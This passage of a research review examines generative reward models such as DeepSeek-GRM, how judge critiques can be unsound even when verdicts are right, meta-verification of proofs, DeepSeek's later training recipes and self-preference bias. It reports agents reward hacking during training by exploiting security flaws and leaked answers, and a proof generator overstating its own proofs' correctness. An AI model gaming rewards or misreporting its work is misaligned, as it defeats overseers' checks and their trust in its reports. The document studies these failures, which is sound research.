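The small model doesn't necessarily save computation either. According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3 activates only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while Gemma 2 uses all 27 billion. If the judgments are about equally long, eight from the small model take almost six times as much computation as one from the large model, before counting the meta model. The small model's advantage is that it needs far less memory and fits on cheaper hardware.

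A later project, *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), provides a cleaner comparison. It trained judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same data. The smaller judge averaged 68.4% with one judgment and 70.3% with five votes, while the larger one averaged 70.1% with one judgment. Five votes thus helped the smaller judge about as much as doubling its size. The larger judge reached 73.0% with five votes, so the gains from size and voting can be combined.

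### Questions with a right answer

Voting did little to improve DeepSeek-GRM's weak performance on questions with verifiable answers. With 32 votes, its score on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 60.4%, still far below the scalar model's 66.7%. The gap was widest on programming exercises, where the scalar model scored 68.8%. DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1%, no better than chance, and 49.9% with 32 votes. Voting can amplify a slight tendency to pick the right program, but DeepSeek-GRM showed no such tendency on these exercises. The meta model barely helped with them, although it raised the score on instruction-following questions from 61.0% to 70.4%.

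DeepSeek-GRM did much better when its prompt included the correct answer. Its score on PPE Correctness rose to 91.6%, including 97.5% on mathematics and 86.6% on programming. The model could evidently compare an answer with a solution but often couldn't work out the solution itself, and sampling 32 more judgments doesn't provide one.

Longer reasoning might help more than sampling many judgments on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems at length, scored 95.6% on the Reasoning category of RewardBench, compared with 86.9% for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes. DeepSeek tested R1 on only 300 RewardBench examples because of the cost, and its overall score there was an unremarkable 84.9%.

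In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested breadth and depth separately. For breadth, they sampled several judgments of the same answers, merged the principles from those judgments into one long list and trained a judge on the result. This is similar to voting, except that a single critique contains the different viewpoints. For depth, they trained a judge to solve the problem first and then assess the answers against its own solution.

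More viewpoints seem to help a judge on matters of preference but hurt it on questions of correctness. An ordinary judge at the same stage of training scored 68.2% on preference and 72.2% on correctness. The broad judge scored 69.3% on preference and 70.2% on correctness, while the deep judge showed the opposite pattern, with 65.9% and 72.8%.

DeepSeek's training can partly avoid the weakness because rules already supply the rewards for most mathematics and code. The weakness still matters for mixed requests, such as whether to refinance a mortgage, where the advice should be clear and sensible but also depends on correct calculations.

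### The cost of a judgment

A generative judge already needs far more computation than a scalar model, and voting multiplies that computation. Liu and colleagues concede that this inefficiency discourages large-scale use in reinforcement learning. They point out that the judgments can run in parallel, so eight take little longer than one. Running them in parallel does not reduce the total computation.

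Suppose a policy model writes eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts. A scalar model has to compute 80,000 scores. DeepSeek-GRM can score all eight answers to a prompt in one judgment, so with 32 votes per prompt it has to write 320,000 judgments, which the meta model then has to read. Judging each answer separately would take eight times as many. On the RMB questions with several answers, scoring the whole list together changed DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by half a point or less compared with judging the answers in pairs.

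There may be a limit to how many answers should share a prompt. Buvanesh and colleagues found that their judges ranked solutions better when they saw them in groups than one at a time, but on coding problems, groups of eight produced more bias than smaller groups.

Fewer than 32 votes may be enough. In DeepSeek's results, going from eight votes to 32 added 0.4 points without the meta model and 0.8 with it, for four times as much sampling. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tested a rubric-based judge with one, five and nine votes, and almost all of the improvement came by the fifth vote. Accuracy went from 31.9% to 45.0% and then to 45.7% on a test of precise instruction-following, and from 69.8% to 70.5% and then to 70.4% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category.

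Even two votes can be useful in training. *Writing-Zero* (2025) used a pairwise generative judge to train a model for creative writing, and found that the model wrote better when the judge voted twice on each comparison. This is more direct evidence than a benchmark score for the judge, because it measures the policy model that the rewards are supposed to improve.

Other researchers have tried to make each judgment cheaper:

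- *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) has the judge write out its reasoning only when it is uncertain.
- *Judging in Latent Space* compresses the written evaluation into the model's internal representations. This saves tokens but gives up the readable critique.
- The judge in *OpenRubrics* works from a rubric based on the prompt alone, so a developer can store the rubric and use it again for new answers. DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles after seeing the answers, which lets it tailor them more closely but makes them harder to reuse.

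In *OpenRubrics*, the reasoning judges took between 26 and 382 seconds to judge 100 examples. The project's own 8-billion-parameter judge took 131 seconds, including the time to write new rubrics.

### Later tests of accuracy

Many later papers compare DeepSeek-GRM with other models without having run it. *ReasonGRM* (2025) and *Reason Only When Needed* both give the 27B model 86.0 on RewardBench and 69.0 on RMB, the same figures DeepSeek published. *ReasonGRM* leaves the model's score blank for RM-Bench, which DeepSeek hadn't used. These tables show higher scores for newer judges, such as 91.4 on RewardBench for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, but they don't confirm DeepSeek's results.

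Zhang and colleagues report a lower RewardBench score for the smaller 16B version, 76.8 compared with the 82.9 DeepSeek had reported. A different prompt or a different way of averaging the categories could explain some of the gap. Across five benchmarks, the 16B judge averaged 65.2, while their own judge, Mix-GRM, averaged 79.4 with half as many parameters and far less training data.

This is a poor result for the 16B judge but not necessarily for DeepSeek's method, because DeepSeek built that judge on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model from 2024, while Mix-GRM started from the newer Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge on Qwen3 with 9,000 examples and no special method, and it averaged 73.3. The 16B judge matched it on preference, at 68.2%, but scored lower on correctness, at 66.5% against 72.2%. No one appears to have published an independent test of the 27B model with 32 votes and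 the meta model, the combination behind DeepSeek's best result.

General-purpose models have since overtaken DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench. In the same comparison, from March 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 95.3. DeepSeek-GRM had needed 32 votes and a meta model to reach 90.4. Strong judges now have little room to improve on RewardBench, but much more on PPE, where the same two models scored only 69.0 and 76.4.

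Long documents are difficult too. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked judges to rank research reports, most of them 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The best scalar model averaged 63.8%, slightly behind DeepSeek-V3 at 64.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 66.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 78.9%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had helped produce the reference rankings, so part of that lead may reflect shared preferences.

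## Does a correct verdict mean the written reasons are sound?

DeepSeek-GRM's benchmark scores measure only whether its verdicts are correct, regardless of the reasons in its critiques. But a developer would read the critiques to find out what the training rewards. A critique can be unsound, meaning that it makes false claims about the answers or focuses on something trivial, or unfaithful, meaning that the model reached its verdict for other reasons.

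### Nothing in the training checks the critique

SPCT's reinforcement learning gives a judgment +1 if the answer labelled best gets the top score and −1 if it doesn't. The meta reward model also learned only from verdicts, so neither model's training checked whether critiques were true, and a judgment that invented a fault could get the same reward as one that identified a real fault.

In the JavaScript example that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the meta model, the third judgment correctly ranks program 1 below program 2. Read literally, though, its critique falsely states that program 1 fails to add the two preceding terms of the sequence. The meta model gave this judgment the highest score of the three.

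Liu and colleagues noticed a related problem while collecting training data. For some hard queries, they told the judge which answer was labelled best, hoping it would judge more of them correctly. The judge then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek's researchers drew ten wrong verdicts at random from DeepSeek-GRM's results on each benchmark and sorted them by hand. Most of the errors were in the critiques. The model couldn't handle some complex answers, made mistakes in tasks such as counting and pattern matching, or lacked expert knowledge. The principles were right in most cases, but the model sometimes gave them weights that led to the wrong scores. In a few cases, the person checking the errors disagreed with the benchmark's label. The sample is small and contains only wrong verdicts, so it cannot show how often a correct verdict comes with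 a bad critique.

In one of the published failures, it is hard to say what went wrong. A user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply are incorrect. In one new answer, the assistant admits that it has no live data and explains where to find prices. In the other, it offers a table of "updated" prices. DeepSeek-GRM had no way to look up the prices, but it gave price accuracy the largest weight, 30%, and credited the second answer with doing well on it. It still preferred the first answer, by 7 to 5, although the second was labelled as better. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the judge's inability to check the prices. But if the prices were invented, the verdict was reasonable and the label was wrong.

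### How often do right verdicts come with poor reasons?

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a verdict spuriously correct if it matches the label but the critique misses the factor that decided the comparison. In the paper's example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge rightly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but only because it uses bullet points.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair of answers, then checked whether a judge's critique identified the same decisive factor. For HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences, Gemini based the reference on those explanations. For two other datasets it had only the label, so the HelpSteer3 results are the most informative.

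| Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

These judges score within five points of one another on verdicts, but the soundness of their reasons varies widely. Longer reasoning improved the critiques of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worsened those of DeepSeek-V3.2. Lai and colleagues give no figure for DeepSeek-GRM. The nearest comparison is RRM-32B, a specialised judge that was also trained with rewards for its verdicts, and it had the highest spurious share.

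The measure is imperfect because two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, and a critique that gives the other reason counts as spurious. It may also favour critiques that resemble Gemini's own. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 5.6% when it was the judge. But on 53 critiques that people also checked, Gemini's judgments mostly matched theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

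Rewarding only the verdict can make the reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the spurious share rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a different measure, the share of separate points in human explanations that a judge's critique recovered. Verdict-only training reduced this share from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, which suggests that the judge often chose a winner first and justified the choice afterwards.

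Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that judges can reach correct verdicts through flawed reasoning because there are so few possible verdicts. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number in mathematics, but a judge choosing between two answers can guess correctly half the time. In their tests, correct mathematical answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, but flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct preference verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. DeepSeek-GRM's ten-point scale doesn't avoid this problem, because its training reward depends only on which answer scored highest.

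### Checking the faults in a proof

DeepSeek's most direct attempt to check critiques of mathematical proofs came in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to write proofs in ordinary language. A proof often has no final number to compare with a known answer, so they needed a judge, which they call a verifier.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. They then trained the verifier with reinforcement learning. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the reward for the score was

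$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This had the same weakness as SPCT. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by scoring it 0 and inventing a fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians provided the training labels by rating the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1. The meta-verifier's rating then became part of the verifier's reward:

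$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, an analysis with a correct score gets a reward of 0 if every fault it reports is false. The rewards below are for a proof with one fatal error, which the mathematicians scored 0.

| Verifier's analysis | Its score | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
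|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the real error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the meta-verifier approves an analysis that missed a fatal error. This follows its instructions, which are to check only for false alarms. The comparison with the mathematicians' score penalises missed errors.

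The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Ratings by mathematicians before and after this training would be stronger evidence, but Shao and colleagues do not report any.

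They then used the verifier to train a proof generator. An untrained generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. So they made it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score $s$ for the proof, and $R_Z$ is the reward for the generator's assessment $Z$, in which it gives its own proof the score $s'$. The generator always gets more reward for reporting a flaw accurately than for claiming the proof is perfect, and still more for fixing the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. A proof with a fatal error gets 0.24 if the generator reports the error accurately and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. A proof that deserves a score of 0.5 gets a reward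 of 0.62 with an accurate assessment and at most 0.50 with a claim of perfection.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the majority decides whether the fault is real.
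3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure. In those rounds, the accuracy of the critiques affected training as well as readability, because an invented fault that passed the check would train the next verifier to reject a valid proof.

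The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded its solutions. The model used a lot of computation on each problem. It started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not train a generator without meta-verification for comparison, so we don't know how much meta-verification contributed to these results.

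### What could replace a checkable fault?

Meta-verification suits proofs because a reported fault is a claim about a particular step. A second reader can check that claim, which Shao and colleagues found easier than finding the fault. Once the reader has confirmed the fault, the scoring rules determine how much it matters.

Less of a critique can be checked when the answers give advice. Suppose a critique compares two answers about leaving a job, and faults one for ignoring the user's savings and the other for its harsh tone. A second model can confirm that the first answer never mentions savings, but it has no rule for deciding which fault matters more.

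Some faults in open-ended answers are still easy to check, such as exceeding a character limit, which a program can detect. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the human annotators took to mean characters. They preferred the second of two answers because the first broke the limit, left out the game's name and used hashtags, although the second missed part of the brief. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second answer and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but found none of them, and praised that answer's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters.

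People's explanations could serve as the reference for faults that no program can check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tests this on 49 critiques that its researchers had marked as correct or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it assessed the critiques directly, and 92% of the time when it compared their main points with those in a human critique. GPT-5 mini improved more, from 49% to 86%. The test is small, so each critique counts for about two percentage points, but the differences are large.

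Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, so the same project trained a model on HelpSteer3 to predict how well a critique would match a human one, then used it to reward critiques on other data. This is close to DeepSeek's meta reward model, except that the training labels reflect the reasons as well as the verdict. The researchers had to keep retraining this model alongside the judge, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. With the extra reward, a 7-billion-parameter judge's average score across seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper prints the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven individual scores.

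Human explanations also reflect what the annotators thought was important. If they prefer sympathy to tidy formatting, a judge trained to match their reasons learns that preference too. But the meta-verifier can check whether a reported fault in a proof is real without deciding which qualities matter more.

### Supervising each criterion

A more recent paper, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), introduced STEP-GRM, a judge trained with separate supervision for each part of its critique. Like DeepSeek-GRM, it writes criteria to suit each query. It then decides which of two answers is better on each criterion, or calls a tie, before giving a final verdict.

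The judge first learned this format from examples written by a much larger Qwen model. Chen and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final verdicts and adding two other signals.

One training method uses reference rubrics, which are not given to the judge when it writes an evaluation. The same model then processes the evaluation again with the reference rubric included. Training gives more weight to words that become more probable with the rubric, which steers the judge towards similar criteria. The finished judge works without the rubric.

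The other signal comes from a separate model, called a probe, that is given the two answers and a single criterion. It isn't given the judge's other criteria or final verdict, so it can't follow the judge's overall choice. The reward is the share of criteria on which the judge and the probe agree. Suppose the judge rates answer A higher on all four of its criteria, but the probe rates A higher on two, B higher on one and the two answers equal on the fourth. This part of the reward is then 0.5, even if A is the right verdict.

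Chen and colleagues tested the judge against human explanations in HelpSteer3. The middle column shows how closely the judge's criteria matched those explanations, and the last column shows how often the judge was right about the criteria that matched.

| Version | Correct final verdicts | Match with human criteria | Correct on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
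| Rewarded only for verdicts | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Verdict-only training again improved the final choice while making the reasoning worse. The reference rubrics helped more with the choice of criteria, and the probe helped more with the judgments about them. The probe can't replace a proof checker, because it learned from the same large model's judgments and may repeat its mistakes. But the improvement also appeared when measured against human explanations, which the probe had not supplied. About a third of the judgments on matched criteria were still wrong.

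### Do the reasons matter if the verdict is right?

A developer might reply that unsound critiques don't matter for training, because the policy model learns only from the scores. Two judges that give every answer the same score will train the same model, even if their critiques differ. Anthropic's early experiments give this view some support, because inaccurate critiques often still led to less harmful revisions. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, too, better critiques did not make the verifier's scores more accurate.

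The reply holds only if the judge's verdicts stay right as the policy model changes. The judge that favors bullet points may do well on existing answers if the more thoughtful ones happen to use them. Once training has pushed the policy model toward bullet points, it can add them to cold and unhelpful advice, and the judge will reward that advice. A test on existing answers would not reveal this.

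Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost identical verdict accuracy on three benchmarks. RRM-32B had the higher spurious share on all three. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy model, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy model kept improving on other tests when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. The two judges also differ in size and training, which could have contributed to the different results.

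Their main experiment is better controlled. They trained judges on the same data, rewarding some for correct verdicts alone and others only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. They then used each judge to train a policy model and tested the resulting models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding, instruction-following and general conversation. The policy model averaged 53.9 before this training.

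| Judge | Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Spurious share | Policy model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no judge training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no judge training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The 8B judges are the best evidence against the developer's reply. Rewarding reasons barely changed their verdict accuracy, but the policy model scored 2.1 points higher than the verdict-only version. The 14B judges fit this pattern less well, because verdict-only training made their reasons worse and the policy model still improved slightly. Across all the judges they tested, Lai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the policy model's results and the share of HelpSteer3 cases with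 both a right verdict and sound reasons. The correlation with verdict accuracy alone was 0.37. They tested so few judges that adding more could change these figures a good deal.

In two other experiments, policy models also did better when trained with a reasons-based judge than with a verdict-only judge. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a policy model scored 69.1% on creative writing when its judge had learned from human reasons, against 62.0% with a verdict-only judge. But the first judge also gave more accurate verdicts on two benchmarks, which may explain part of the gain. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a policy model trained with the reasons-based judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge and lost 39%, while writing shorter answers. Chen and colleagues also report good results from policy models trained with STEP-GRM, but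 they did not train one with their verdict-only judge for comparison.

In all these comparisons, the judges trained on reasons received extra information from people or a stronger model. That information may have taught them what to look for, whether or not their written critiques determined their verdicts. The results are a good reason to supervise reasons, but they do not show that the critiques are faithful. A more direct test would be to change the feature a critique cites and see whether the verdict changes. For example, if a critique cites sympathy as the reason for preferring an answer, researchers could remove the sympathetic sentences and keep the bullet points.

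## Do DeepSeek's later models use this method, and can a model judge itself fairly?

DeepSeek's recent models learn partly from written judgments, but the company has not said that it uses SPCT to train them. Liu and colleagues left online reinforcement learning, in which the judge scores new answers while the policy model is still training, for future work. By December 2025, DeepSeek was using a generative reward model in this way for DeepSeek-V3.2. In 2026, it had DeepSeek-V4 judge its own answers during training.

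### From separate reward models to rubrics

For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek used rules to reward reasoning and two reward models for open-ended answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model produced scalar scores and was trained on DeepSeek-V3's pairwise judgments.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a different arrangement. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and writing, then trained one general model on their answers. It next trained the general model with reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks at once. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning and for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. It also penalised excessive length and rewarded answers that kept to one language. For general tasks, it used a generative reward model "where each prompt has its own rubrics for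 evaluation".

That phrase is most of what DeepSeek says about the judge in its account of V3.2's rewards. DeepSeek doesn't identify the model there, say who wrote the rubrics or give a number of votes. The arrangement resembles DeepSeek-GRM, which is given some general criteria and told to add criteria and weights for the query before it scores the answers. But DeepSeek-GRM writes new criteria for each judgment, so they can change from one vote to the next. If DeepSeek wrote V3.2's rubrics in advance, the judge applied the same criteria to every answer to a prompt, and a bad criterion affected all of them.

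V3.2-Speciale is an experimental version of V3.2 trained only on reasoning data. DeepSeek says it used the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, the project that trained a verifier to check mathematical proofs, to train this model, but it makes no such statement about SPCT.

### One model as writer and judge

DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 on April 24 in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company says it no longer uses scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, because those models need extensive human annotation. It still uses rules and test cases where they work.

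DeepSeek again began with specialists. Its description of their training implies roughly these steps:

1. A specialist learns from good examples in its field.
2. It writes a group of answers to each new prompt.
3. If no rule can check the answers, the same network evaluates them, using data that DeepSeek has prepared with rubrics.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring answers more likely.
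5. Reinforcement learning also trains the network to judge better.

The last step is the closest to SPCT, which also used reinforcement learning to improve a judge that writes its reasons. But DeepSeek-GRM was a separate model with 27 billion parameters. V4 uses all the same parameters to write and to judge, so training that changes its writing can also change its judgments.

DeepSeek doesn't say what it rewards the judge for. The reward is probably based on human ratings, since the company says the method needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The reward rules from SPCT and DeepSeekMath-V2 would both work with such data. DeepSeek also doesn't give the number of annotations or the number of judgments per answer.

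Using one network to both generate and judge answers saves memory, an advantage DeepSeek doesn't mention. A separate judge as large as V4-Pro would need memory for another 1.6 trillion parameters.

### Merging the specialists

V3.2's judge scored the general model's answers. In V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher would have given each next token. More than ten specialists served as teachers. The training minimises

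$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match.

Suppose only two words could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is

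$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. DeepSeek makes this comparison over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens and found this more stable than using only the token the student chose.

The formula contains no score from a judge, so V4's self-judgment affects the final model only through the specialists. That influence can still be harmful. If a writing specialist has learned to pad its advice because its judge scored long answers higher, the student learns to copy the padding. Other teachers might reduce the padding, but distillation has no step that identifies it as a fault.

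### What changed in V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on September 10, 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes no new post-training algorithm. The company followed V4's recipe and used more than 40 teachers in the final distillation. V4.1-Flash's specialists may have judged themselves as V4's did, but the paper's account of post-training doesn't mention a generative reward model or rubrics.

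Most of the new work went into tasks that a program can check. DeepSeek trained the model to build such tasks, each with a problem, a working environment and a way to verify the result, and gave higher rewards for difficult tasks without serious flaws. For coding tasks, one agent designs the task and another sets up the software and tests. Several more then try to solve it, and an inspection agent looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the improvement from this stage to better data and environments, though it doesn't report an experiment that isolates their effect.

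One part of the reward needs no judge at all. Users can request a reasoning effort $b$ from 1 to 100, and training penalises long reasoning less when they ask for more:

$$r^{\text{len}}=-\min\left\{C_{\max},\;k(b)\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\},\qquad k(b)=k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, and $C_{\max}$ caps the penalty. $k_0$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\tau$ sets how quickly it shrinks as effort rises from its minimum, $b_{\min}$. If $\tau$ were 25, raising the effort from 50 to 75 would cut the penalty per token by 63%. Training compares an answer only with others at the same effort, so brief answers at low effort aren't judged against thorough ones at high effort.

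DeepSeek frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking during training, even when programs checked their results. Some agents exploited security flaws in the system around them, and some found answers leaking from the servers that supply software packages. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each agent could reach. In 2024 it had preferred rules because they left a model little room for manipulation, but an agent that can run commands may be able to tamper with the test.

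| Model | Release | Documented rewards for open-ended answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | A reward model, and votes guided by a constitution | V3 for the votes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Scores for helpfulness and safety | Separate reward models |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Generative judgments with rubrics for each prompt | Not identified |
| DeepSeek-V4 preview | April 2026 | Generative judgments, with rubric-guided data | The policy model |
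| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | No separate description; the recipe follows V4 | Not identified |

DeepSeek reports using generative judges for V3.2 and V4, and training V4's judge with reinforcement learning. Its accounts of the rewards for V3.2, V4 and V4.1-Flash don't name SPCT. The 2025 research probably influenced V4, since the same company had worked on the same problem a year earlier. But DeepSeek could have reused the idea of training a judge, without adopting SPCT's principles, reward rule or meta reward model.

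### Does the judge prefer its own answers?

A model may grade answers using the same learned sense of quality it uses to write them, so it could overrate its own work. This bias is known as self-preference.

Peng (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. Peng wrote 60 tasks about business, technology and travel, each in three forms: a short request, a detailed specification in JSON (a data format), and a specification in ordinary prose. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi answered all of them. DeepSeek-V3 then rated the 540 answers from 1 to 5 for how well they served the user's purpose.

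| Model that wrote the answers | Short request | JSON | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.93 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.15 | 3.67 | 4.48 |
| Kimi | 3.95 | 3.70 | 4.33 |

Each figure is an average over 60 answers, so the judge gave full marks to all of DeepSeek-V3's answers to the prose prompts. Peng considers this a sign of substantial self-serving bias.

The same scores could appear if DeepSeek-V3 had written better answers. Peng makes this argument elsewhere in the paper, where DeepSeek-V3's high and consistent scores on the JSON prompts count as evidence that it follows instructions well. Those scores came from the same judge. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max on the short requests combines two quantities:

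$$4.93-4.15 = 0.78 = \underbrace{(q_D-q_Q)}_{\text{difference in quality}}+\underbrace{(b_D-b_Q)}_{\text{difference in bias}}$$

The gap between the judge's average scores can't show how much comes from quality and how much from bias. If people who didn't know which model had written each answer had given the two models' answers averages of 4.65 and 4.15 on the same scale, 0.50 of the gap would reflect quality and 0.28 would reflect the judge's bias. If their averages had matched the judge's, there would be no sign of self-preference. Peng had no human ratings of these answers and no second judge, so the bias could be large, small or absent. Another language model could help separate quality from bias, but it might also be biased.

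Peng repeated the main analysis without DeepSeek-V3's answers, and the standardised difference in favour of prose specifications over short requests rose from 0.37 to 0.50. DeepSeek-V3's scores on the short requests were already so close to 5 that they had almost no room to rise. The repeat analysis shows that Peng's conclusion about prompts doesn't depend on DeepSeek-V3's answers, but it can't show whether those answers were scored fairly.

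### In training, every answer is the model's own

Peng's judge compared DeepSeek-V3 with rival models. When a V4 specialist learns from its own judgments, all the answers in a group come from that specialist. If it gives every answer the same bonus, the bonus disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. A general bias toward its own answers therefore does less harm than readers might infer from Peng's table.

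If a model scores some of its own answers higher than others because of a bias, that bias doesn't cancel out when the answers are compared. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to answers that use the model's most familiar phrases, training can promote those answers over better ones, just as it can promote long answers when a judge favors length.

This process can reinforce itself, because the model writes the familiar phrases more often and may come to expect them in a good answer. A study of self-preference in training would therefore need to test whether the judge favors a model's more typical answers over equally good but less typical ones from the same model, which Peng's experiment doesn't do.

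If every answer in a group gets 5 out of 5, subtracting the group's average leaves each with zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A judge as generous as the one in Peng's experiment could therefore waste much of the training, even if it didn't favor particular answers. Rating on a finer scale or comparing answers directly would help.

### Mistakes that writer and judge share

A model can also grade its own work unfairly without favoring it. Suppose it has learned that the deadline for appealing a parking fine is 14 days, when it is actually 28. It gives the wrong deadline in an answer and, as judge, doesn't mark it as wrong. It would miss the same mistake in another model's answer. Voting doesn't help, because most of the votes repeat the error.

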